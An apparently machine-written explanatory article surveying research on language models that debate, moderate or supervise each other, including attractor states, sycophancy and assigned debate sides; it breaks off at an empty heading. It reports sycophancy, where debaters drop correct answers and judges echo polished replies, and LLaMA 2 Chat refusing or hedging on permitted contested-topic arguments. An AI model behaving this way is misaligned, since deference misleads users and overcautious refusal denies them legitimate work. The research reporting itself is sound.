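# Using One Language Model to Moderate, Steer or Supervise Another

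## Roles, channels and aims when one model directs another

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, a person writes one half of the conversation and the model writes the other. Developers can also have a second model write the person's half, and can have one of the models direct the conversation by asking the questions, keeping it on topic, ending it, picking a winner, or writing instructions for another model. Some products already use one model to direct others. For example, Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes how the main model in Claude Code, the AI company's programming tool, hands parts of a job to "subagents", which are further copies of Claude that work in parallel.

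The idea predates ChatGPT. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, so that a person could supervise systems that knew more than the person did. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, language models were then too weak to debate in words, so the three ran a toy experiment on images of digits instead. By 2023 models could hold a conversation. Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, had one model play a role such as stock trader and give instructions to another playing a role such as programmer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, published the same year, introduced a debate without a human judge, in which models exchange answers to arrive at a better one. Chang (2024), in *SocraSynth*, had a human moderate a debate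 between two models, with a setting for how contentious they should be. Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, trained a model to be the moderator.

### How two models hold a conversation

Two language models communicate through an ordinary program, since they have no direct connection. The program copies one model's output into the other's input, then does the same in reverse.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. "System" and "developer" messages contain instructions from OpenAI and from whoever built the application. "User" messages contain what a person typed, or any other data the developer wants to supply. "Tool" messages contain the output of other programs, and "assistant" messages contain the model's own replies. The model plays only the assistant,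 so when two models talk, each is usually the assistant in its own copy of the conversation and receives the other's words as "user" messages. The program sets these labels, and a developer may even send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. A model cannot tell from the labels whether it is talking to a person.

Anthropic's guidance for Claude likewise treats whoever speaks in the human turn as a user, because that status depends on the speaker's role, "not … what kind of entity they are".

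Before the first turn, the program gives each model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. The prompts in *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (2025) are typical. The system prompt contains the debate topic, a level for each of five personality traits, a 50-word limit on replies, and an instruction to address the previous argument without repeating it. The user message contains only the label "Previous Argument" and the other model's last reply. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, also put a side and a set of supporting reasons into each system prompt. They call a conversation between copies of one model self-play, and one between different models mixed-play.

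There is no "moderator" label in this scheme. The program has to file the moderator's messages under one of the existing labels, and the choice matters. By OpenAI's rules a developer message outranks a user message, a later message displaces an earlier one of the same rank where the two conflict, and quoted text has no authority by default. A moderator that writes "stay on the question" as a developer message therefore outranks the other debater. The same sentence in the user slot ranks no higher than the opponent's words, and the opponent speaks next. (These are rules that OpenAI wants its models to follow. How reliably they do so is a separate matter.)

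The whole process is a loop, and a little notation helps; most of it follows Hu and colleagues. Call the question $x$ and the reply of debater $i$ in round $t$ $r_i^t$, where a round is one cycle in which every debater has spoken once. The transcript $H_t$ is the text of the conversation up to that point. After each round the program adds the new replies to the transcript, and the moderator $M$ reads the result and chooses an action $a_t$:

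$$H_t = H_{t-1} + (r_1^t, \dots, r_N^t), \qquad a_t = M(x, H_t)$$

If $a_t$ is a message, the program adds it to the transcript and starts round $t+1$. If $a_t$ is STOP, the loop ends and $H_t$ goes to whoever decides the answer.

Real systems simplify this setup. The moderator that Hu and colleagues trained has only two actions, CONTINUE and STOP. It reads the question and the latest round, not the whole of $H_t$, and each debater reads only what the others wrote in the previous round. This reduces how much text each model reads, but a moderator that reads only the latest round cannot detect that a debater has changed its answer unless the debater's reply mentions it.

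### Five roles

Authors use words like "moderator", "judge" and "critic" loosely. The definitions here go by what a model reads and what it may do.

| Role | What it reads | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | The question and the transcript, or part of it | Ask, redirect, allot turns, end the conversation |
| Debater | The question, its own instructions, the others' replies | Argue for an answer or a position |
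| Judge (a model or a person) | The question and the debate | Decide which answer wins |
| Monitor | Another model's output | Flag problems, without otherwise taking part |
| Adviser | The task, and often the work so far | Write hints or instructions for the model that does the task |

One model can hold two of these jobs. The moderator in Hu and colleagues' system is also the judge, because it gives the final answer when it stops the debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge may interact with the debaters between turns, which is part of a moderator's work. The instructing model in *CAMEL* is an adviser that also decides when the task is complete. *CAMEL* also includes a critic, which can choose between proposals (a judge's job) or comment on them (an adviser's).

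An invented exchange illustrates all five. Two debaters are asked whether a price that a shop raises by 20 per cent, then cuts by 20 per cent, ends up higher than, lower than or the same as the original. In round 1, debater A answers "lower", and debater B answers "the same, because the two changes cancel out". In round 2, A writes "You're right, they do cancel", so both are now wrong. A monitor compares A's two replies and flags that A changed its answer without a calculation. The moderator then asks both debaters to work the sum from a starting price of 100 pounds (action $a_2$). An adviser assigned to A adds a line to A's instructions, which B never sees, telling A to calculate the second 20 per cent on the raised price. In round 3, A gets 120, then 96, and returns to "lower", while B goes off topic and writes about why shops like round discounts. The moderator then ends the debate (action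 $a_3$, STOP). The judge reads the transcript and picks "lower".

A's reply in round 2 shows sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a view because another speaker holds it, not because of the reasons given. Researchers first studied sycophancy between models and people. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that if a model is told it is wrong, it will apologise and grant that two plus two is five. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) formally defines sycophancy in debates between models, with one form for each role. A sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to agree with someone else's incorrect one, and a sycophantic judge echoes a confident or polished reply despite its errors. The definition's general clause describes sycophancy as putting harmony ahead of the model's assigned objectives. This seems too broad, since it could also cover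 a debater who gives up an assigned side because the other side made a good argument. In practice, persuasion and deference are hard to tell apart, because the changed answer looks the same in the transcript.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes sycophancy mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people's ratings of replies shape the model. According to the paper, this training penalises dissent. That can't be the full explanation, because Ko and Geiping point out that sycophancy also occurs in models trained with feedback based on a written list of principles. Whatever the cause, the message format probably makes sycophancy worse in a debate, since the opponent's words appear where a user's messages normally would, and the model has learned to please users.

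### What the moderator can reach

The invented exchange did not alter either debater. A model's behaviour comes from its weights (the numbers learned in training) and the text in its input, and an ordinary moderator affects only the text and the order of turns. If A is asked the price question again in a fresh conversation, it is as likely to give way as it was the first time. This limit applies even to a trained moderator. Hu and colleagues changed their moderator's weights but not the debaters' weights.

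The moderator's actions also differ greatly in how firmly they bind the debaters. If it returns STOP, the program ends the conversation and the debaters can't prevent it. If it gives B the next turn, A has to wait. But "work the sum from 100" is only a request, and it works only if the debater complies. Li and colleagues ran into this problem in preliminary runs, where models swapped roles, repeated instructions back instead of acting on them, or sent each other messages without end. Part of the remedy was to add lines such as "Never flip roles!" to the system prompts, but these lines are also requests.

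In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, the judge's verdict is a training signal. Two copies of a system play the debate game many times, and training pushes each towards a higher chance of winning, so the judge's decisions affect the weights. Neither Chang's moderator nor Hu and colleagues' can change the debaters' weights, so each has to work with the debaters as they are.

### Three aims

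Whether a moderator has done well depends on what the conversation is for, and the literature has three quite different purposes in view.

The most common aim is a more accurate answer. Each question has a known correct answer $y^*$, the system returns an answer $\hat{y}$, and the score is the share of questions where the two match. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* used this score to compare debate with single models on six tasks, and reported that debate did better. Hu and colleagues train their moderator to improve the same score. For this aim, agreement between the debaters is useful if they agree on the right answer and harmful otherwise.

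Irving and colleagues designed a zero-sum debate game to better inform a judge. Both debaters see the question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements, and then the judge reads the debate and names a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge knew about neither the passport problem nor the way round it, and learns of both because each debater has a reason to bring up what the other left out. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical claim. The debate succeeds if the judge decides correctly more often with it than without it. It is of little use if the debaters settle their differences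 in the first round, because the judge then hears no objections.

The third purpose is to produce a varied or realistic exchange of views on questions that may have no correct answer. Chang gives the example of whether Musk should have bought Twitter, and asks the judging models to assess whether the arguments are reasonable, not whether they are true. Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, sets aside the answer and studies the interaction between the models. Without a correct answer, the quality of an exchange is much harder to define. A researcher might count distinct arguments or compare the exchange with human conversation, and these measures may disagree. Quick consensus is usually a bad sign, even when the conclusion is sensible.

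### Controllability

Controllability is how far the moderator's instructions change the other models' behaviour as intended, compared with the same conversation without them. It is separate from these aims, because instructions can have exactly the intended effect and still serve none of the aims. It has four parts.

Compliance is whether the debater did what the moderator asked. In the invented exchange, A worked the sum from 100 pounds as asked, and B did not. Compliance is the easiest part to check and to read too much into, because the debater might have done the same thing without being asked.

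The effect is the part that rules this out. Pick something measurable in a transcript, such as the share of replies that address the question, and call its average over many runs $\bar{m}$. Then

$$\text{effect} = \bar{m}_{\text{moderated}} - \bar{m}_{\text{unmoderated}}$$

where both sets of runs use the same models, questions and number of rounds. One run cannot supply this. A went back to "lower" after the moderator's request, but also after the adviser's private hint, and perhaps it would have recovered with neither.

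Persistence is how many turns the change lasts. The moderator's message moves further back in the transcript with each round. If a debater stays on the subject for only one reply, it has complied, but the moderator has little control over it.

Side effects are any changes other than the one requested. A request for more disagreement might also produce longer replies, or objections that the debater would drop as soon as it was questioned. A request for agreement might lead the debaters to agree on a wrong answer.

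Reza had two copies of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, debate 100 topics for five rounds with instructions to be contrarian. Another model moderated, either as a neutral chair or as an active "Consensus Builder". With the consensus builder, the debaters' final positions moved towards agreement and fewer debates ended with the two far apart, while the debaters' self-rated confidence and mental effort stayed the same. Reza concludes that the moderator changed the outcome from outside and left the debaters' style of reasoning intact. The change in outcome is well supported for this model, but the claim about reasoning relies on self-reports, which Reza grants are only proxies for what goes on inside a model. Because both sets of debates had a moderator, the comparison measures the difference between two moderators, not the effect of having one.

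## How two models behave with no moderator

The baseline for judging a moderator is the same conversation without one. Two models left alone usually stop arguing before the program ends the conversation. They start to agree, then thank each other or repeat themselves, and a given model tends to do this in much the same way whatever the subject. Researchers call the style or subject that a conversation settles into an attractor, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems for a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points.

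### Twenty turns on twenty topics

The most detailed measurements come from Ko and Geiping, who had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, including the death penalty, school uniforms and Pokémon Go, for 20 turns each. One model argued in favor and the other against. The system prompt placed both in a "vibrant online discussion forum", and each conversation opened with a neutral remark about the topic. Nobody then intervened or asked for a conclusion. Most of the models were small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in ten-turn conversations with itself, because of the cost.

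Another model, gpt-oss-20B, then scored every reply. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement with the previous speaker rose from 0.28 to 0.69, on a scale where −1 is flat rejection and 1 is full endorsement. Rebuttals fell from 16 to 6 per cent of the argumentative moves, and the models also hedged less. Since this happened even between debaters with opposite instructions, a moderator whose job is to build consensus would get a good deal of it without intervening.

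### Where each model ends up

To compare whole conversations, Ko and Geiping turned every reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Replies about zoos would naturally land near other replies about zoos, so they subtracted the average embedding for the topic from each one:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i - \bar{e}_{\text{topic}(i)}$$

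What remains reflects the model's writing style more than the topic. A conversation's endpoint is its last reply. Averaging the two roles gives each model a cloud of self-play endpoints, one per topic.

The basin separation score compares the distance to the nearest other cloud with the size of the model's own:

$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

Here $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between an endpoint of model $A$ and an endpoint of model $B$, and $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of $A$'s endpoints from their centre $\mu_A$. The scores ranged from 4.08 for Gemini Flash to 1.50 for Nemotron, a small open model from Nvidia. Ko and Geiping take any value above one as a sign that a model has its own region.

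That threshold is too easy. The average squared distance between two clouds is the sum of their two spreads and the squared distance between their centres, so the formula can be rewritten as

$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

where $B$ is the nearest rival. This can't fall below one, even if the two clouds coincide, and two identical clouds would score 2. A second score in the paper's appendix leaves out the automatic 1 and gives Nemotron 0.50. In other words, Gemini Flash's endpoints lie closer to Nemotron's centre, by average squared distance, than Nemotron's own endpoints do. The same holds for Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus. Clouds in 384 dimensions can still be easy to tell apart when this happens, so the regions may well be distinct. But the score doesn't establish it.

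There is better, though modest, evidence that the model predicts a conversation's ending weakly, but better than the topic does. Ko and Geiping grouped the endpoints by model and then by topic, and scored each grouping with the silhouette, a standard measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1. The score was 0.066 for model and −0.032 for topic. Random relabelling almost never produced a score as high as the one for model.

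They also checked whether the debate format or chance produced the pattern. When both copies of a model were given the neutral role of "discussant", with no side to defend, the conversations still separated by model. When they repeated selected self-play debates with three random seeds (the numbers that fix a model's random choices), the repeats ended in comparable regions. Both checks rely on inspecting plots, but they make it unlikely that the endings come only from adversarial roles or from a single unusual run.

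If a model's conversations converged, its replies on different topics should be more alike at the end than at the start. This was true of Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but for the other five models, replies on different topics grew less alike. "Attractor" is therefore a fair term for a model's habits of style, but it only loosely describes where its conversations go. Ko and Geiping themselves write of broad basins rather than single points.

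### Which model gives way

In mixed-play each model has a partner with different habits. Ko and Geiping measured how far each moves by drawing a line between two points: $s_A$, where model $A$ ends up when it debates itself, and $s_B$, where $B$ ends up when it does the same. If $m_{A|B}$ is $A$'s endpoint when it debates $B$, the pull on $A$ is

$$\alpha_{A|B} = \frac{(m_{A|B} - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

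A pull of 0 means that $A$ made no progress along the line, and a pull of 1 means that it went all the way to its partner's usual ending. Dominance is the difference between the two models' pulls:

$$\Delta_{A \succ B} = \alpha_{B|A} - \alpha_{A|B}$$

It is positive when $B$ moves further towards $A$ than $A$ moves towards $B$.

| Model | Basin separation score | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first | Average pull towards partner |
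|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 2.59 | self-play only |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 (one partner) |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

Claude Haiku moved least and had the most effect on the other models. Its dominance was 0.54 over Nemotron, 0.51 over GPT-4o mini, 0.48 over Gemini Flash and 0.26 over Grok. Against Qwen it was 0.04, with an interval that includes zero, so that pair is a draw. Qwen dominated Gemini Flash (0.40) and Nemotron (0.28), and it dominated Grok in both orders of the pair (0.26 and 0.23).

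GPT-4.1 nano had the largest pull, but it was paired only with GPT-4o mini. In that pair, nano moved about two thirds of the way along the line and GPT-4o mini moved about 30% of the way, so together they closed nearly the whole gap in that direction. The evidence that Nemotron yields to its partners is stronger, because its average covers five of them.

Most pairs did not fully converge. Mixed-play endpoints were on average 24 per cent closer together than the same two models' self-play endpoints, ranging from 68 per cent closer (GPT-4o mini and nano) to 1 per cent further apart (Grok and Gemini Flash). The ranking also depends on the method. When Ko and Geiping averaged the endpoints over topics before measuring instead of after, the sign of the dominance score flipped in 7 of 17 comparisons. They have a sound reason to match topics first, since averaging hides movements that cancel out.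 Still, I trust Haiku's dominance over its weaker partners more than the order of the models in the middle.

The transcripts show more clearly than the geometry why Haiku pulls its partners. Haiku comments on the conversation far more than the other models do. In a debate about banning phones in schools, it asked Gemini Flash Lite whether the two had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini praised the question as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began analysing the conversation too. The habit probably spreads because it is hard to answer a remark about the conversation without making another one, whereas a debater can answer an argument about phones in any style. Haiku raised its partners' share of such commentary by 0.15 on average, and no other model raised its partners' share by more than 0.04.

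GPT-4.1 nano has the opposite habit of acknowledging and paraphrasing the last message in self-play, and a model that restates its partner's message also picks up its partner's wording. Its one partner also came from the same developer, which may have made the gap easier to close. Both explanations are interpretations of the transcripts. Nobody has yet changed how much Haiku comments, or how much nano paraphrases, and measured the pull again.

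### How the conversations end

The program asks for a reply every turn, so a model that has finished can only say so, and the other model then has to answer, which leads to a farewell loop. The forum post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* reproduces a conversation in which two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed that "Resting here feels right", thanked each other several times, and ended up exchanging single dots.

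Other pairs praise each other more and more. Ko and Geiping describe a school-uniform debate in which Gemini Flash Lite expressed mild appreciation and GPT-4o mini returned it. By the later turns, Gemini was calling its partner's dedication "truly inspiring", GPT-4o mini was replying in kind, and the two were hardly debating uniforms. In the forum post, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, started by asking how each of them produces a reply. After many compliments, Claude wrote, "We are the universe giggling at its own reflection".

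Plain repetition is common too. In a debate about phones in schools, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano traded near-identical paragraphs about responsible citizenship. Nemotron repeated its own slogans word for word. Ko and Geiping measured the word overlap between consecutive turns on a scale from 0 to 1, and it settled between 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models. For Grok and Claude it rose only to about 0.2. Claude Haiku got stuck repeatedly pointing out that the conversation was looping. In a debate about New Year's resolutions, it announced that it needed to "gently interrupt this pattern", after already making similar interruptions several times. Pointing out the loop didn't end it, so the debate still needed a moderator that could end the conversation.

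The best-known ending is the "spiritual bliss" attractor of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic described in May 2025 in the model's system card (the report on its testing and behaviour). According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, with a vocabulary that shrank to almost nothing. Later Claude models show traces of this. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that were assigned to debate were writing "Stillness shared" and "Here." within ten turns, and the dots from Sonnet 4.5 seem related. Neither case provides a rate to compare with the 90 per cent.

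Informal forum experiments from early 2026 compared other models under looser conditions, with 30 turns and openings such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and protocols, while copies of Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into strings of invented compound words. When a system prompt forbade GPT-5.2's usual subjects, the two copies still produced a full branching decision system by turn 22. When the experimenter also told them to talk about climbing, they stayed on the subject but discussed it like engineers diagnosing a fault. The experiments included only a handful of runs per model, so they at most suggest that an instruction at the start can control the subject of a conversation more easily than its style.

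### A pair that changed course

The forum post takes its title from a conversation that was an exception. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given a system prompt that left them free to discuss anything, and a single dot as the first message. For seven messages they talked about being language models and about how they tend to discuss that. In the eighth, one copy wrote that the exchange had become "almost too comfortable" and proposed a story about two AIs trying to recover something they had lost. They wrote it together over the next several messages, then exchanged thanks and dots.

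The author regenerated the eighth message to see whether this was a fluke. With extended reasoning on (a mode in which the model writes out its thinking before it replies), both reruns led to joint storytelling. With it off, two of three reruns did, and those two took longer.

Readers of the post suggested that Sonnet 4.5 might have changed direction because of new training, either against sycophancy or on long tasks in which a model has to notice that it is stuck. But when the author had Kimi K2 write the eighth message instead, Kimi also announced a change of direction. The author concluded that something earlier in the conversation, and not only the model, might be responsible. The conversation still deteriorated after Kimi's message, as Kimi set stricter and stricter rules for each reply until the two models were sending each other palindromes ("refer", "refer", "deed", "deed").

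The case is mildly encouraging for moderation because one message with a concrete task moved the conversation off its subject for several turns, and a moderator could send such a message on purpose. The case also shows that the change can be temporary.

### Why it happens

One explanation, which Ko and Geiping take from the writer Scott Alexander, is that each model returns a slightly stronger version of what it received. These increases compound, so if every reply were 5 per cent more effusive than the last, the twentieth would be about 2.7 times as effusive as the opening message. The praise between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite seems to have escalated in this way.

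The flattery scores fit amplification less well. In the first three turns, all six models that Ko and Geiping scored for flattery were between 0.34 and 0.40. By the end, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen had risen to about 0.54, while Claude Haiku and Grok had fallen to about 0.15. If amplification is at work, the visible level of a trait at the start doesn't predict whether it will rise or fall. Copies of a model with no assigned side also settled on a steady opinion and did not become more extreme.

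A second possibility is that repetition reinforces itself. A language model predicts what comes next from the text so far, so a phrase that has appeared several times becomes more likely to appear again. Ko and Geiping report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to paraphrase a text over and over ends up alternating between two versions. That experiment has no partner to flatter and no conversation to close, so loops can arise without either. Self-reinforcing repetition can't explain everything, because Claude and Grok reuse few words from turn to turn and their conversations still have recognisable endings.

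The earlier text in a conversation also affects more than a model's wording. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, a forum post that Ko and Geiping cite, the author fed 1,000 long conversations to DeepSeek v3 and asked it after each one what it was "feeling". The answers fell into five clusters, and a simple statistical model could predict the cluster from the conversation moderately well (a kappa of 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A commenter objected that the strange question may have created the clusters. No second model took part, so the post offers little evidence about how two models interact.

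The remaining explanation is that developers train chatbots to act as a helpful assistant to a person, and with no person present the models fall back on whatever their training reinforced most, such as politeness, gratitude or offers to build something. The same informal experiments of early 2026 partly tested this with Olmo, a family of open models whose developer releases versions from different stages of training. Early in the stage where the model learns from example conversations, two copies repeated single words and phrases. Later in that stage, they swapped whole paragraphs. Training on preferences between answers produced more varied conversations, and after a long final stage of reinforcement learning, most conversations faded into brief, serene phrases. The comparison shows that training changes how the conversations end, but it does not test whether the absence of a person matters.

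The paraphrasing experiment isolates repetition from any social cause, and the Olmo comparison comes close to isolating the stage of training, though with very few conversations. No experiment here isolates amplification. That would require editing a single reply to add or remove praise, leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged, and tracking the difference over later turns. The right remedy for a moderator depends on the cause. Showing the debaters less of the old transcript should help if repetition is the main cause, while a moderator that writes as a user with a real request might do more if the cause is the lack of a human participant.

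## Assigning sides to debaters and holding them there

In the unmoderated debates, the two models drifted towards agreement even though each had a side to argue. It is easiest to counter this before the first turn, when a developer decides which models take part, which side each one argues, what reasons each one gets and how hard to push them to disagree. Fixed sides suit a debate in front of a judge or an exchange meant to show a range of views. If the aim is simply a correct answer, holding a debater to its side can do harm, because it should drop a wrong answer when it meets a good argument against it.

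### Choosing models, sides and reasons

Two copies of one model are equally able, so neither side wins by having the stronger debater. But the copies share built-in opinions, and on most topics one of them has to argue against its own leaning. Two different models may lean different ways, but the more persuasive model can win with the worse case, and some models lead their partners to adopt their habits. Chang tried both arrangements. Two copies of GPT-4 debated whether to regulate language models in academic research, and GPT-4 debated Google's Bard on a medical diagnosis.

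One side of a motion may be easier to win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates between ten models on six motions from competitive school debating. They rewrote the motions to spell out what each side had to prove, but a panel of AI judges still gave the opposition about 70 per cent of the wins. The judges could give the same debate different verdicts, so the figure may reflect the judges more than the motions. Either way, it makes sense to run every motion twice, swapping the sides the second time.

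A developer can also supply the reasons for each side. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, gave their debaters a one-sentence argument to develop, and avoided topics with only one defensible side, such as whether it is wrong to destroy someone else's property. Chang instead had the two debaters propose ten topics and cut them to five before the debate began. Supplying the reasons makes runs easier to compare, but debaters who choose their own may raise points the developer hadn't thought of.

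### How hard to disagree

The contentiousness setting in Chang's SocraSynth is a number between 0 and 1, which the moderator includes in the debaters' instructions. In a test on gene editing, GPT-4 at 0.9 wrote that it "should NOT be allowed". At 0.5 it weighed both sides, and at 0 it praised a "groundbreaking advance". The algorithm starts at 0.9 and divides the setting by 1.2 before each round of rebuttals, so that in round $k$ it is

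$$c_k = \frac{0.9}{1.2^k}$$

The rebuttals end when the setting falls to 0.1 or when a score for argument quality drops. On this schedule, the setting falls below 0.1 after 13 reductions. Chang's policy debate ran for only three to five rounds, which would leave the setting between 0.52 and 0.36. The reported experiments mostly compare 0.9 with 0.3 instead.

The gene-editing answers show that this dial changes a debater's position as well as its tone. The same happened in the debate on academic research. At 0.9, agent A argued for regulation, and agent B argued for self-regulation, community standards and industry certification. When Chang lowered the setting to 0.3, agent A began to recommend all three of B's alternatives. This is useful for a closing compromise, but a moderator who wants a calmer debate between two firm sides would need to ask for courtesy and, separately, hold each agent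 to its position.

A high contentiousness setting doesn't guarantee that a debater will hold its position either. In the medical case, which also started at 0.9, Bard switched from its diagnosis of jaundice to GPT-4's diagnosis of hepatitis after two rounds. The change was reasonable, since jaundice is a symptom of hepatitis. Chang's evidence consists of case studies with GPT-4 and other models of its time. AI judges preferred the debate on academic research to an ordinary question-and-answer session, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contentiousness setting.

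### Refusing to argue a side

Some models won't argue the side they are assigned. Li, Chen and colleagues asked models to write statements for and against 80 contested topics, such as whether organ donation should be mandatory. GPT-4 then read each statement without knowing the assigned side and estimated how much of it supported or opposed the topic. The "controversy controllability" score is the share of statements that stayed on the assigned side. It measures compliance, as defined earlier.

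LLaMA 2 Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, scored 0.31 in its 7-billion-parameter version and 0.33 in its 13-billion version. The smaller version kept to its side in only 20 per cent of the statements meant to support a topic. Vicuna 7B, which other developers built on the same underlying model, scored 0.85, so LLaMA 2 Chat was probably capable of keeping to its side. Li, Chen and colleagues blame its strict safety training, which led it to refuse or to look for a safe middle ground. Their score doesn't separate those two reactions. It also comes from topics on which reasonable people disagree, so it doesn't measure how often a model would refuse to defend a claim that it classes as false. Nor does a high score show that a model argues well, since Alpaca, an older and weaker model, reached 0.91 largely by repeating the argument in its prompt.

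Their remedy, DEBATunE, trains a model on statements produced in debate. Two copies of GPT-3.5 argue opposite sides of a topic for two rounds, each answering the other's objections. One of them then uses the whole debate to write a final statement for its side. Li, Chen and colleagues did this for 630 topics and fine-tuned (further trained) a small Llama model to produce the final statement when given only the topic, the side and the one-sentence argument.

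The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.97. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the debate. A model trained on GPT-3.5's statements on the same topics without debate scored 0.88. One round of debate raised this to 0.95, and a third round brought no improvement over the second. Almost all of the gain was in statements against a topic, where one round raised the score from 0.81 to 0.95. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a debater who has faced an opponent learns to answer objections in advance.

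People then checked 100 statements from DEBATunE and 100 from Vicuna. Each set included every statement that GPT-4 had marked as bad, and the rest were ones it had marked as good. The checkers judged 11 of the DEBATunE statements and 53 of the Vicuna statements bad, but because of how the sets were chosen, these counts aren't failure rates. If nearly all the other statements were fine, as a further check suggested, the rates over all 480 statements from each model are about 2 per cent for DEBATunE and 11 per cent for Vicuna, which is still a clear improvement. In this test, each model wrote a single statement with no opponent replying. The results therefore show that DEBATunE helps a model take a side, but not whether the model would keep it for 20 turns.

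### Sliding back to the built-in opinion

A model that accepts its side may still abandon it gradually. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, each with opinions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A Republican, a Democrat and a third speaker, whose only instruction was "You are an American", then debated one of these issues. This "default" speaker represented the model's own opinion. Before the debate and after every round of replies, each speaker rated the seriousness of the issue from 0 to 10. The transcript left out these ratings so that they couldn't influence later replies.

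Across 40 debates per issue, the default speaker kept its position and the partisans moved towards it, mostly in the first cycle. On every issue except immigration, the default speaker leaned Democratic and the Republicans moved the most. The partisans moved in the same direction when the default speaker was absent. In debates between two Republicans, both also became more moderate, whereas people in like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. Politeness alone wouldn't explain why opponents converge near the model's own opinion, or why two allies move towards it, though it might bring opponents together somewhere in the middle.

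To test whether the model's own opinion was the cause, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed it. They had a Republican character answer 100 political questions 20 times each, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the 2,000 answers. The speakers' life stories stayed the same, but all the speakers shifted in the Republican direction. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. This is strong evidence that a model's own opinion affects the positions its characters end up with, at least in these older models. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that interaction among like-minded debaters also shifted attitudes, so the make-up of the group matters too.

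Fine-tuning could be a remedy, but it can reduce the model's general knowledge. Under the heaviest version of the basic training, the default speaker's rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to 1.9, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 48.6. Adding a stage in which the model learned to prefer Republican answers over Democratic ones lowered the rating to 0.4 and left the test score at 57.0. The training shifted the views of every speaker that used the model, so a debate between a firm Republican and a firm Democrat would need two separately trained models.

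The built-in opinion isn't fixed either. *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) had two copies of a model argue opposite sides in front of a third, neutral copy. The third copy first rated its agreement with a statement on a scale from −10 to 10. The debaters gave two speeches each, and the program repeated their assignments before every speech. The third copy then read the debate and rated its agreement again.

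| Listener | Average shift after a fair debate | Average shift when its own side argued badly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Large | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| GPT-4 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Llama 70B | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama 7B | 8.82 | 8.91 |

The figures are for political questions. In the second kind of debate, the program told the debater on the listener's original side to argue poorly, and that debater hesitated and contradicted itself. In one such debate, the listener's rating of the claim that a company's only social responsibility is profit rose from −8 to −2. Mistral Large moved much further when its original side was argued poorly, so the quality of the arguments seems to have mattered. Llama 7B moved almost nine points in both kinds of debate, so the quality of the arguments seems to have made little difference to it. GPT-4's answers already varied by 1.36 points (one standard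 deviation) when Rennard and colleagues repeated the question without a debate, so its shift after a fair debate is weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks.

The design also makes it hard to compare the sides, because the debater who agreed with the statement always spoke last. Rennard and colleagues measured the listener's opinion, so their results don't show whether the debaters kept to their sides. They do show that a careless assignment can shift the opinion of whoever reads the debate, since one weakly prompted debater changed the outcome for several models.

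### Losing or swapping the role

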